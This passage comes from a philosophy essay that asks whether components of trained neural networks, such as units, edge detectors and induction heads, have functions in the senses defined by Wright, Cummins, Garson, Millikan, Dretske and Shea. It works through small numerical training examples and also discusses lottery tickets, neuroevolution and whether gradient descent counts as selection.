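Suppose the input and target are always 1, and the loss is half the squared error (the half only removes a factor of 2 from the updates). Both of unit 1's weights start at 0.5 and both of unit 2's at 0.1, so unit 1 contributes 0.25 and unit 2 contributes 0.01. The output is 0.26, which is 0.74 too low.

With a learning rate of 0.1, v₁ rises by the learning rate times the error times unit 1's activation, or 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.037. The error signal that reaches unit 1 is the error times v₁, or 0.37, so u₁ also rises by 0.037. Unit 2's weights each rise by 0.0074. Each of the four weights therefore grows by 7.4 per cent, and both units' contributions grow by a factor of 1.074², or about 1.15. The two units also share the same error at every later step, so unit 1's contribution is always 25 times unit 2's.

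| Steps of training | Unit 1 contributes | Unit 2 contributes | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.012 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.703 | 0.028 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 0.923 | 0.037 | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| In the limit | 25/26 ≈ 0.962 | 1/26 ≈ 0.038 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 1's weights grow from 0.5 to about 0.98 because of what unit 1 contributes. If we had blocked its contribution from the start, neither weight would have moved. This comparison avoids the difficulty in Sober's family tree, where changing the selection may mean the individual never exists. Here the same unit, with the same starting weights, exists in both versions and ends up different because its effects were different.

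Suppose we delete unit 1 after training. The output falls to 0.038, and the error is large again. If training continues, unit 2 grows. It supplies 99 per cent of the target after 38 more steps, and all of it in the limit. Unit 2 was a functional equivalent of unit 1 all along, but it needs further training to take over, whereas the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do not.

So far, nothing in the example removes a unit that has stopped contributing. With its contribution blocked, unit 1 would keep its weights of 0.5 forever, simply because nothing changes them. Many engineers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

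new w = old w + η × δ × a − η × λ × w

With λ at 0.01 and the learning rate still at 0.1, weight decay removes a thousandth of each weight per step. A disconnected unit gets no error signal to make up the loss, so after 1,000 steps its weights have fallen to about 37 per cent of their earlier values (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The connected units stop growing when the output reaches 0.99, because the remaining error of 0.01 then adds a thousandth to each weight per step, exactly as much as decay removes. Unit 1 now keeps its large weights only while it keeps contributing, so its contribution helps explain why it persists as well as how it grew.

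### What the contribution leaves unexplained

The example shows that one of Cummins's reasons for rejecting (A) fails for networks in training, because a part's effects there are causally relevant to its presence. It does not show that (A) is true, since (A) is a claim about the point of ascribing functions, and a researcher who says that unit 1 supplies most of the output may want to explain only the output. Cummins could reply that he denied the causal relevance of a part's effects for natural structures, and that a trained network is an artifact. But his exception for artifacts relies on a different cause. When a designer puts a part into a machine, he points out, the relevant cause is at most the designer's belief that the part will do the job, not its actually doing it. Gradient descent requires no such belief about unit 1 and depends on the unit's actual effect on the output.

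Once engineers deploy a trained network with its weights fixed, nothing a component does for users changes that component. What it did during training may still explain why it is there, but what it does now doesn't.

Functional equivalents also remain a problem. Unit 1 produces most of the output, and unit 2 very little, because unit 1 started with larger weights. If we had swapped the starting weights, unit 2 would have ended up producing 25/26 of the output, and if we had made them equal, each unit would have ended up producing half. Unit 1's contribution was 25 times as large as unit 2's before training and grew by 25 times as much at every step, so the ratio never changed. This complicates the question of whether gradient descent is a kind of selection.

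If someone drops a ball on a surface with a hollow in it, we can often explain where the ball comes to rest by the shape of the surface, without knowing where it started or which way it rolled. According to Birch's dissertation, we can explain complex traits similarly, because cumulative selection will carry a population to the same peak of fitness from many starting points. In our network, the output likewise reaches 1 from a wide range of starting weights. But how the units divide the work depends on those weights, because every division that adds up to 1 has the same loss of zero. The loss therefore explains why the network contains something that does the job, much as Cummins said that circulation would explain why we have a circulator but not why we have a heart. To explain why unit 1 does the job, we also need the starting weights.

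A component's contribution also differs from what the gradient measures, which is the effect of a tiny change in one weight while all the others stay fixed. After the two-unit network has been trained without weight decay, deleting unit 1 would raise the loss from 0 to about 0.46, yet the gradient for each of its weights is zero. So the damage from ablating a component doesn't show how large the gradients that built it were, or which of its effects they depended on.

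A unit can even start to grow before it contributes anything. Suppose a network has a single unit with u = 0 and v = 0.5, and the input and target are still 1. The unit's activation is zero, so it contributes nothing and the error is 1. The error signal reaching the unit is 1 × 0.5, which raises u to 0.05 in one step, and the unit now contributes 0.025. The error, the input and the unit's initial outgoing weight caused that step, not anything the unit had done. If both weights had started at zero, the unit would never have changed, however useful it might have become.

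McClamrock similarly concedes that in evolution, a structure's function doesn't explain the mutation that first produced it. Unlike mutation, gradient descent tends to reduce the loss even with the first change, but a contribution that a component has not yet made still cannot explain why it first appeared. Wright's formula fits the component's later growth, but for the first step we can say only that a slightly different unit would have lowered the loss.

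## Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Under Wright's formula, a trained component can have a function simply because its effects helped to build it. The selected-effects account also requires training to have selected the component for the effect, a condition that the leak in the laboratory hose fails. If gradient descent isn't a kind of selection, an induction head has no selected-effects function, no matter how much its copying shaped its weights.

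### Copies and rivals

Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, looked for a definition that would cover biological evolution, the immune system's reaction to foreign substances and learning from rewards, without being so general that it was empty. They define selection as replication, variation and interaction with the environment, where replication alternates with interaction so that how a variant fares affects how much of the next round descends from it. They add that evolution, immune reactions and learning from rewards are all extremely wasteful, and that this waste is the main reason they can produce new and complex things.

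In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury (2008) applies this definition, with a looser standard of copying, to how people and animals learn. She begins with rocks on a beach, where the waves wear down the soft ones first, so after a while mostly hard ones are left. But nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for surviving the waves. Kingsbury calls this sorting, and thinks it is not selection because rocks leave no descendants.

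Learning from rewards may well pass Kingsbury's test. A pigeon in a box tries various behaviours, and pecking a button that releases food becomes more frequent while the others die out. But much human learning doesn't work this way. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually comes to believe it without having considered any other city. Even a gardener who tests one theory after another about growing tomatoes is an awkward case, because the theory that works stays but stops producing modified versions, and Kingsbury's definition requires success at reproducing, not just surviving. In *Learning and Selection Processes*, Artiga (2010) defends the view that learning from rewards can create functions, but concedes that many other kinds of learning involve no selection.

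Gradient descent comes closer to copying than one might expect. Kingsbury proposes that B is a copy of A only if they share some properties, A causes B to exist, and B would have lacked some of those properties if A had lacked them. All these conditions hold if A is a network after 1,000 steps of training and B is the same network after 1,001. But Kingsbury points out that the conditions are necessary, not sufficient. They also hold if A is the food someone ate last week and B is the food it gave them the energy to get this week, and B isn't a copy of A in that case.

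The definition also fails to fit because each version of the network has exactly one successor. The computer calculates a change from the slopes of the loss and makes it, and in the plain form of the method it doesn't check afterwards whether the loss went down. There are no sibling networks with different changes that could do better or worse than this successor.

The biologist Richard Lewontin distinguished variational change from transformational change. A collection changes variationally when its members differ and some kinds become more common and others less common. It changes transformationally when the members themselves change, as a cluster of stars does when its stars age. Darwin's theory explains evolution as variational change. Training a neural network looks like a plain case of transformational change, since a single network gradually becomes able to do a task.

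The changes are also directed. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, whereas gradient descent calculates which small changes would reduce the loss. That alone doesn't rule out selection, which can act on variants that didn't arise at random, as Garson (2012) notes about connections between neurons in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*. But the better the changes are to begin with, the less selection contributes.

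### Retention without copying

So far, the unit of selection has been a whole network, but it could instead be the parts inside a network, which do exist side by side. These parts don't reproduce, so Kingsbury's definition excludes them, but Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that reproduction isn't necessary. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it to be copied more than others in the same population, or to last better than they did. Garson calls the latter differential retention.

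Garson's model case is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. After a few months, most of these kittens' cells responded only to the open eye, and the cells didn't recover when the other eye could see again. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept roughly the normal number of cells that respond to either eye, which suggests that disuse alone didn't cause the loss. Hubel and Wiesel inferred that the active connections from the open eye had driven out the others. According to Garson, a surviving synapse therefore has the function of doing whatever caused it to survive, which here is carrying visual information.

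Garson addresses people who already accept the selected-effects account. Most accept it because it separates functions from accidents, explains why a trait is present, and allows for malfunction. Some extend it to trial-and-error learning for the same reasons. Garson argues that competition between synapses meets all three demands equally well, so it is arbitrary to insist on copying.

Without that requirement, Garson needs another way to exclude the rocks on the beach. He says they aren't a population, because how long one rock lasts doesn't affect how long the others last. The philosopher Karen Neander raised a harder case, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answers that in a proper population, each member affects the prospects of many others. He measures this "linkage" by dividing the number of pairs that interact by the number of possible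 pairs. Ten rocks stacked in a flat pyramid have 18 points of contact out of a possible 45, which gives a linkage of 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within two weeks only one remains connected. Linkage is nearly perfect there, because if one synapse succeeds, all the others fail.

This answer may not be enough. If we put the ten rocks in a rotating drum, every rock will eventually grind against every other and linkage will rise to 1, but it is still hard to believe that the hardness of the last rock has a function. Garson can reply that his theory covers only biological functions, which was one of his two reasons for excluding rocks in 2012. But the same restriction would exclude artificial networks, so anyone who wants to extend his account to them has to drop it and find another reason to exclude the rocks in the drum.

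### Growing and competing

Garson contrasts selection with construction, another kind of change in which the brain builds or strengthens connections where they are in use. The standard example is Hebb's rule, which says that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Nothing else has to grow weaker. Garson holds that construction can amplify existing functions but never creates new ones.

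He has a good reason to insist on this. Activity in the brain nearly always strengthens the connections that carry it, so if strengthening connections were enough to give activity a function, even an epileptic seizure might have one. Francis Crick complained that almost any theory of the brain could count as a theory of synaptic selection, because every theory has to explain why some connections grow stronger and others weaker. Garson replies that selection occurs only where the connections affect one another's chances of lasting. Suppose the connection from neuron A to neuron C gets stronger while the one from B to D gets weaker. If the two changes are unrelated, no selection has occurred, even if the four neurons are next to each other.

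Gradient descent looks a lot like construction. It changes each weight in proportion to the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activation. Hebb's rule has a similar form, but uses the receiving neuron's activity instead of the error signal. In both cases a connection grows through use, without any need to try out alternatives.

But units in a network usually affect one another, because they share an error. In the earlier network with two units, each unit's contribution reduced the error left for the other to correct. If twenty units feed a single output, every pair interacts in this way, and their linkage is 1. Garson's condition on populations is therefore easy to meet. It is less clear that the two units differ in retention. Unit 1 ended up making most of the total contribution, but unit 2's contribution also rose a little. Garson describes a case in which one synapse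 grows more than another without threatening it, and counts this as differential retention because the two belong to one population. If we accept this, almost all learning from a shared error counts as selection, and Crick's complaint is hard to answer.

The example gives a clearer case if all four weights start at 0.3 and unit 2's input is 0.5 instead of 1, half as strong as unit 1's. The learning rate is still 0.1, and weight decay still removes a thousandth of each weight per step. The error makes unit 1's weights grow by 0.1 × error per step, as a fraction of their size, and unit 2's by 0.05 × error.

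On its own, unit 2 would grow until the error had fallen to 0.02. Its growth would then exactly balance the decay, and it would supply 0.98 of the target indefinitely. With unit 1 present, the error keeps falling towards 0.01. At an error of 0.01, unit 2 gains half a thousandth per step and loses a thousandth, so it shrinks, and its contribution halves about every 700 steps until almost nothing is left.

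Unit 2 disappears because unit 1 does the same job with a stronger signal, and unit 2 would have survived if unit 1 had been silent. The kittens' synapses fit the same pattern. By contrast, weight decay shrinks a disconnected unit whether or not another unit competes with it. The two-unit example satisfies Garson's definition, apart from its restriction to biology, and is variational in Lewontin's sense, since one of the two units drops out. But the result depends on weight decay, because without it unit 2 would stop growing and stay the same size.

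### Lottery tickets and races

Large networks contain far more than two units, and some evidence suggests that only a minority of their connections matter much. Frankle and Carbin (2019), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image-recognition networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained again. The reduced networks, often with less than a fifth of the original weights, learned at least as fast as the full ones and reached about the same accuracy. When Frankle and Carbin gave the reduced networks new random starting values, the networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets because their starting weights had been lucky.

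Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent seeks out and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. In their experiment, the researchers deleted the other weights themselves and showed that the remaining subnetwork could learn the task alone. This doesn't show that it beat other subnetworks inside the full network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that in larger networks the method worked only if they reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began. In those networks, the ticket therefore depends partly on early training and not only on the random initial weights.

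Another experiment comes much closer to differential retention. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) left every weight at its random starting value and learned only which connections to keep. In a large image-recognition network, they found a subnetwork that performed as well as a smaller network trained in the usual way. Each layer kept a fixed share of its connections, so adding one meant dropping another, much like the muscle fibre with one place to fill. The method used gradient descent to adjust the scores that determined which connections stayed, so gradient descent can drive retention. In ordinary training, however, it changes the connections themselves.

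*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives the most exact result on competition during ordinary training. It covers simplified networks in which gates switch whole pathways on or off depending on the input, and each open pathway only multiplies and adds. Under certain conditions, including small starting weights and data with a convenient structure, training reduces to a race between pathways. A pathway that is active on more of the data learns faster, and once it has removed most of the error, little is left to drive learning in the slower ones. The race therefore favours pathways that several tasks can share.

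The gates are the main limitation, because the researchers set them in advance, whereas an ordinary network has to learn when each unit should be active. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) narrowed this gap in *Make Haste Slowly* by relating gated networks to networks whose units replace negative sums with zero. They found that training favoured structured components that were reusable in several contexts but not strictly separate. That makes it harder to say what won, since two overlapping pathways may both succeed because of the same units. As with the two units, a pathway can also lose a race without being eliminated. The theory supports the idea that components compete to reduce the error, but whether it also supports selection depends on what happens to the components that lose.

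### Evolution by small mutations

A mathematical result challenges the argument that gradient descent involves no competition between variants. In *Correspondence Between Neuroevolution and Gradient Descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) studied a procedure that repeatedly copies a network with small random mutations to its weights, then compares the losses of the mutant and its parent to decide which to keep. They proved that as the mutations become very small, this process becomes gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many independent runs cancels the noise and leaves gradient descent.

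A version with one weight shows why. Let g be the slope of the loss, and suppose it is positive, so that lowering the weight helps. Each mutation moves the weight up or down by a small amount s, with equal probability. The computer always keeps a mutant that lowers the loss. It keeps one that raises the loss by gs with probability e^(−βgs), where a larger β means a stricter test. The average change per trial is then

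½ × (−s) + ½ × s × e^(−βgs) ≈ −½βs² × g

This is the rule for gradient descent with a learning rate of ½βs². With g = 2, s = 0.01 and β = 5, the average change is about −0.0005. Each mutation moves the weight by 0.01, twenty times as far, so the downward drift is visible only over many trials.

The result assumes that mutations are small and that each mutant competes only with its parent. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) later derived a similar equivalence, in certain settings, for algorithms based on a biological model of adaptation.

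However, a selected-effects theorist can accept the mathematics and still deny that gradient descent selects. The proof shows that evolution and gradient descent take the weights along the same average path. But on the selected-effects account, functions depend on what happened along the way. The evolving network has the weights it does partly because the computer rejected many mutants, and gradient descent involves no mutants.

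The proof does raise a problem for the account itself, though. Two networks could reach the same weights by nearly the same route, one through mutation and the other through gradient descent. In both, a head that copies repeated sequences would have developed because copying lowered the loss. It seems odd to say that the head has a function only in the network whose training discarded mutants, when those mutants left no trace in it. One response is to count both processes as selection, and another is to look for an account of function that doesn't require selection.

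### Choosing among networks and responses

Developers do select in the ordinary sense. They often start several training runs with different settings, save checkpoints (copies of each network during training), and keep whichever does best on a test. Like a breeder, they choose among candidates that already differ. Their choice explains why this network is in use and others aren't, but gradient descent had already built the components of every candidate. In Cummins's terms, the choice trims the set. It also can't favour a component that all the candidates share, so if every run produces induction heads, the developers haven't chosen the winner for having them.

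Some training methods repeat the choice many times. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a group of networks side by side. From time to time, a network that was doing badly received the weights of one that was doing better, and slightly altered training settings. This satisfies all of Hull's conditions, since it involves copying, variation and repeated tests. A component that improved its network's score could spread through the group much as hearts spread among animals, although gradient descent would still build the components between rounds of copying.

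These distinctions matter for a claim in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). On some theories of representation, an internal state can represent something only if a selective process produced it, and they contend that the training of language models meets this condition. In the first of the two main phases they describe, the model learns by gradient descent to predict the next word of existing texts. If selection requires rivals, this phase is a poor example of it, because the text supplies the right answer, much as the book supplied the name of the French capital. The model's possible predictions do compete, since their probabilities must add up to 1, but this doesn't show that its components compete.

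In the second phase, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, people or other AI systems rate responses, and training makes the model more likely to give good ones. This is much more like the pigeon in its box, because the responses are rivals and the better ones become more frequent. But this training may not give functions to the parts of the model that produce the responses. In his discussion of drug addiction, Garson says that reward can give a behaviour a function even if all the changes in the brain are constructive. Likewise, ratings could give a function to a chatbot's habit of apologising, for example, without giving one to any of the heads involved. For a component that gradient descent built while the model was learning to predict text, the claim that it has a function needs evidence of a rival that was displaced because this component did the job better.

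## Can learning give components functions without selection?

The selected-effects account requires a component to have displaced a rival. Wright's formula requires only that (a) X is there because it does Z, and (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there. Clause (b) rules out effects that explain why X is there but do not result from its being there. For example, oxygen is in our blood because it combines readily with haemoglobin, but its function there is to help release energy from food. Combining with haemoglobin satisfies (a) but fails (b), because it is how oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there.

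Neither clause mentions selection. *"Why" Functions*, a later defence of the etiological approach, likewise requires only that the consequence be causally relevant to the item's presence. Selection from a variety of options is one way an item can meet this condition.

### An edge detector

Networks that classify images commonly learn units that respond to edges, where a dark area meets a bright one. A very small version has one unit that receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, p on the left and q on the right. Its activation is

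a = max(0, w₁p + w₂q)

and the network's output is v × a. We train it on two images. One is an edge (p = 0, q = 1) with a target of 1, and the other is a bright surface (p = 1, q = 1) with a target of 0. The loss is half the squared error, added up over both images, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | w₁ (left pixel) | w₂ (right pixel) | v (outgoing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one step | −0.0125 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
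| In the limit | about −0.84 | about 0.84 | about 1.19 |
| In the limit, with the two targets swapped | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |

At the start, the unit responds only to the right pixel, so the output is 0.25 for both images. That is 0.75 too low for the edge and 0.25 too high for the surface. Only the surface has a bright left pixel, so only its error changes w₁, lowering it by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0125. By the end of training, the unit subtracts the left pixel from the right one and responds only when the right one is brighter.

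Let X be the unit with its trained weights, and let Z be signalling edges to the output. Clause (b) holds because the unit signals edges as a result of having those weights. Clause (a) holds for much of the training, since the unit's response to the edge lowered the error on that image, and the updates strengthened the weights that produced the response. But the negative weight on the left pixel grew because the unit kept responding mistakenly to the bright surface, so the unit's mistakes explain part of the detector.

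### Leaks, sticks and gullies

Boorse's leaking hose also satisfies Wright's formula, and so do several other things that nobody thinks have functions. The philosopher Mark Bedau described a stick that floats down a stream, catches on a rock and stays there because the backwash it creates pins it in place. Godfrey-Smith adapts another case from Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream and would wash away if it didn't. Garson mentions a patient whose heart makes a sound that alerts a doctor to a dangerous fault. The doctor treats the fault, so the sound helps explain why the heart is still there.

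Later writers excluded such cases by including biological conditions in the definition. Millikan requires a lineage of reproduced items and a process of selection. The philosopher Buller quotes a stricter definition from Neander: an item's function is what items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind it. Godfrey-Smith accepts a revision like Millikan's but points out that the definition then no longer covers what an individual learns; it also doesn't cover our edge detector.

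Requiring selection is worth its drawbacks only if gradient descent has the same fault as the counterexamples. One difference is that the backwash keeps the stick in place but doesn't make it any better at producing backwash, whereas training gave the unit its sensitivity to edges. But improvement of this kind isn't enough for a function. Rainwater running down a gully deepens it, so the gully carries more water in the next storm. The gully gets better at carrying water because it carries water, and we still wouldn't say that carrying water is its function.

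A better way to distinguish the two is that the water deepens the gully whatever happens downstream, while training strengthens or weakens a unit's contribution depending on whether it brings the output closer to a target. The last row of the table shows that when the targets are swapped, the same unit with the same starting weights ends up registering the brightness of the left pixel.

Koons (1998) describes the approach he traces to Wright and Charles Taylor as higher-order causation, in which the fact that one thing causes another is itself a cause. He warns that this is hard to make sense of, but backpropagation is an unusually literal case of it, since the computer measures each weight's effect on the loss and changes the weight accordingly. Nothing in the stream measures how the stick affects the backwash. This difference seems a good reason to distinguish the edge detector from the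 stick, but it leaves open what a theory of function should require in place of selection.

### Dretske: recruitment

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) answers this question for states that carry information. An internal state C has the function of indicating a condition F if learning recruited C as a cause of some movement M because C indicates F. Roughly, C indicates F if C occurs only when F is the case. Godfrey-Smith points out that this is Wright's formula in a different setting, since C has its place as a cause of M because of something C does.

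Recruitment fits one common way of training networks very well. Developers often take a trained network, freeze its early layers and train only the later weights on a new task. Suppose they freeze our detector's incoming weights at −0.84 and 0.84 and start v at 0. The detector's activation is 0.84 on the edge and 0 on the surface, so only the edge changes v, which rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.84 = 0.084 in the first step. The detector hadn't contributed to the output before that step, so no contribution can explain the change. But it already indicated edges, which is why it was active exactly when the output was too low. Dretske's account can therefore explain the first step, while Wright's formula, applied to contributions, cannot. The detector gets the function of indicating edges. Recruitment explains why it affects the output, but not why the network contained an edge detector to recruit.

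Ordinary training fits Dretske's account less well, because it builds the indicator and connects it at the same time. At the start, our unit's activation was 0.5 on both images, so there was no edge detector to recruit. After one training step, the activation was 0.525 on the edge and 0.5125 on the surface. This first difference arose without recruitment, though a follower of Dretske could say that training recruits such small differences as they appear.

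A more familiar objection is that a state usually indicates several things at once. The finished unit is active only when there is an edge, but also only when the left pixel is dark and only when the target is 1. In our two images, these conditions always occur together. The update depends on the activation and the error, so it is the same whichever condition we say the unit indicates. What learning recruited the unit to indicate therefore depends partly on how we describe the training data.

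### Millikan: functions inherited from a producer

Millikan's theory leaves more room for learning than her appeal to lineages suggests. On her account, an item can have a proper function, her term for what it is supposed to do, in two ways. It may be a reproduction of earlier items that did F, and exist because they did F. Or it may be the product of a device that has F as its own proper function and normally performs F by producing items like this one. In the second case the item's proper function is derived, and the item needs no history of selection of its own.

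Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains derived functions with Millikan's example of a chameleon. The mechanism that rearranges the pigments in its skin has the relational function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than producing any one colour. On a particular leaf it should therefore produce a particular green, and that green has the derived function of hiding the animal from predators, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade. Garson doubted that derived functions could extend to concepts such as communism. Roloff replies that a mechanism for forming concepts could have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just encountered. Someone's concept of democracy would then have the function of collecting information about democracies, although democracy played no part in human evolution.

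A training program, itself an artifact, produced the edge detector. As Roloff stresses, a product has no derived function if its producer has no function, so we need to know where the program's function comes from. One answer stays within Millikan's theory. Programmers copy the code for gradient descent from project to project because earlier copies produced networks that made few errors. The current copy therefore has a function in her first sense, the relational function of fitting a network to whatever examples it receives. Given pictures of zebras and horses, the program should produce a network that distinguishes them, and the network inherits the function of doing so.

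It is harder to say which functions the edge detector inherits. On Roloff's definition, a product inherits only those functions that its producer performs by first making the product. Training reduces classification errors partly by making the detector, so the detector can inherit the function of helping to reduce them. It has the function of signalling edges only if the training program's function includes giving units whatever sensitivities the task requires. It plausibly does, but programmers may have copied the code only because the loss went down, without knowing or caring what the units did.

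On this proposal, the detector exists because the training program did what had enabled earlier copies of the program to survive. The main difficulty is that the theory gives no way to tell whether a unit that does nothing for classification is a failed product with a function or a by-product without one. This is because Millikan allows for malformed items by requiring only that the way an item came about should approximate the normal way, to "some undefined degree".

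Copies also pose a problem. Millikan holds that an exact double of a person, formed by a chance collision of molecules, would have a heart with no proper function. Likewise, a file of random numbers that happened to match our trained weights would contain a detector with no function, although it would classify the same images correctly. If developers instead copy the trained network because it works, and it works partly because of the detector, the copy's detector is a reproduction that exists because the original did its job. It seems to have a direct proper function, whereas the original had only a derived one. Someone who wants functions to reflect history can accept this, but it means that copying a file can change what kind of function a component has without changing any weights.

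### Shea: outcomes that feedback has stabilised

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from what a whole system achieves. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if natural selection, learning with feedback, or the outcome's contribution to an individual organism's survival has stabilised it. Shea also accepts deliberate design in place of stabilisation.

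A good image classifier easily meets these conditions. It recognises zebras in different poses and lighting, and it does so because training corrected its errors. Recognising zebras is therefore one of its task functions, and the edge detector has a function because it contributes to this outcome. This function resembles the one in Cummins's formula (9), but here the system's history fixes the capacity ψ. This answers one of the oldest complaints about the causal-role account, that the capacity depends on what a researcher happens to find interesting.

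Feedback explains why the network recognises zebras, but not necessarily why it contains this detector, because a unit could contribute to recognising zebras without feedback having shaped it to do so. The detector could be treated as a small system in its own right, but most of the robustness belongs to the network. Backpropagation did send the detector its own error signal, and its activation is roughly 0.84 × (q − p) whenever the right pixel is brighter, so it responds to faint edges as well as sharp ones. However, it doesn't respond if the edge moves over by one pixel. The network can cope with such a shift only because it has other detectors.

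Shea avoids the leaking hose counterexample because leaking isn't on the list of stabilising processes. It is fair to ask what the listed processes have in common that the leak lacks. Part of Shea's answer is that stabilising processes and robust outcomes tend to occur together in nature, because a process that stabilises an outcome often makes the system better at producing it in varied conditions. Training on varied images does this, whereas the leak gets no better at knocking people out.

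### Regulation as selection

A recent proposal keeps selection as a requirement but relaxes what counts as selection. Its defenders understand selection as differential reinforcement, in which a process promotes some items and holds others back because of what they do. This includes differential reproduction and what Garson calls differential retention, but it doesn't require a population. For example, an examiner can select a student for a prize even if only one student takes the exam, because the student would not have won it with a worse paper.

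On this view, regulating an organism's body and behaviour is also a form of selection. For example, when blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat cells absorb more glucose and the liver store it. A trait has the purpose of doing Φ if a regulatory mechanism has reinforced it because it tends to bring about Φ. The proposal excludes rocks and marbles in bowls by requiring a specialised subsystem that responds to disturbances, modulates other parts of the organism and works at a different rate from them.

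Training resembles this in several ways. The training program compares the network's outputs with targets and adjusts the weights once per batch, while the network computes an output for every image. Training reinforced the detector's response to edges because that response lowered the error. By the definition just given, the detector would have the function of signalling edges without having been selected over alternatives. Training also explains more than insulin does, because insulin turns existing processes up or down, whereas training first gave the detector the sensitivity that it then reinforced.

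However, a biological regulator is part of the organism it regulates, and the organism's activity sustains it. A network doesn't sustain its training program, and developers usually remove it before anyone uses the network. One could drop the requirement that a system contain and sustain its regulator, since the examiner is not part of the student. But that would remove much of the protection against counterexamples, because the proposal relies on the complexity of self-maintaining organisms to keep functions rare.

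Another objection is that a regulator sets standards for what it regulates but not for itself, unless something else regulates it. If somebody accidentally swapped the targets in our example, training would reinforce the wrong response just as reliably, and on this view that response would have a function. Defenders accept this kind of result for organisms. They imagine bacteria that swim towards a useless substance because their receptors respond to it as they do to food, and say that the purpose of the swimming is to reach the substance, even though evolution did not favour it.

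This proposal also departs far from the selected-effects account it is supposed to extend. If selection can have a single candidate, requiring selection adds little to Wright's formula except a regulator. It may be clearer to say that the regulator is what matters and drop the word "selection".

### Is function now too cheap?

Dretske, Shea and the defenders of regulation all hold that an individual's learning can create functions without competition between rivals. Critics worry that such permissive theories would assign functions to too many things. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Both tend towards an end state, but only the woodpecker has a goal, so a theory based only on such tendencies cannot distinguish them.

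Ernest Nagel faced the same problem with a ball in a bowl. He had proposed that goal-directed systems show plasticity, which means reaching the same end from different starting points, and persistence, which means returning to their course after a disturbance. The ball shows both, and so does our network. If we reduce v from 1.19 to 0.6 after training, the output on the edge falls to about 0.5, and further training brings it back to 1. The two are also mathematically similar, since a ball rolling slowly through thick syrup moves at a speed roughly proportional to the slope beneath it, and gradient descent follows the same rule with loss in place of height.

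Nagel did not count the ball as goal-directed because, unlike a homing torpedo, it lacks internal mechanisms that can work independently of one another. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, argues that attempts to draw such a line between goal-directed systems and others fail. He holds that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree, and the torpedo and the bacterium to larger degrees. He suspects that we dismiss the ball because we understand gravity so well. If someone discovered a law that predicted exactly how a bacterium swims towards food, the swimming would look more mechanical but would be no less directed. The same point counts against dismissing a component's function just because we can write down the update rule that produced it.

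But the comparison with the ball is misplaced, because the ball's position corresponds to all the network's weights together, and a single weight corresponds to one coordinate of that position, such as how far east the ball is. Unlike a coordinate, which does no job for the ball, the edge detector does a job for the network, and we can identify that job by analysing how the network classifies images. Cummins's condition that a component play a part in such an analysis therefore helps to limit which things have functions, even in a theory he would reject. If we also require that training shaped the component according to whether its effects brought the output closer to a target, we exclude the ball, the stick and the gully without needing a condition about rivals.

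Babcock could reply that these requirements only mark a high point on a continuous scale. He measures degree by how far a thing can stray from its course and still return. This measure suits the output of training better than a component. When we deleted unit 1 from the earlier two-unit network and resumed training, the output recovered completely, but unit 1 did not come back.

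## Can designers, users or the system's goals give components their functions?

Unlike a ball in a bowl, a neural network has a designer and users. In *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, Preston writes that philosophers explain the functions of organs without appealing to anyone's intentions, because presumably nobody designed organs, but commonly regard human intentions as necessary for an artifact to have a function. A trained network is an artifact, but like organs, its parts have no designer, so it isn't obvious which approach suits them.

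### The sundial and the fallen stone

According to Cummins, the function of a sundial's pointer explains why the pointer is there only because that function was someone's reason for putting it there. That person believed the pointer would cast a useful shadow and acted on that belief.

He then changes the story so that the "sundial" is a fragment of an ancient building that fell onto a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there. The local people have told the time by it for centuries, so telling the time is still its function, but that function no longer explains why the stone is there. Similarly, a hollow in a rock may have the function of holding holy water even though a glacier made it. Cummins adds in a note that standard use can give a function to something nobody made, such as a stone for sharpening knives. So even for things people use, he separates having a function from being there because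 of that function.

An induction head is part of something people made, but nobody put it there. Training is a deliberate action, so the developers' reasons can explain some of its results. The developers wanted a model that predicts text, which helps explain why they have one. But many different arrangements of parts would have satisfied them, so their reason doesn't explain why this head copies repeated sequences.

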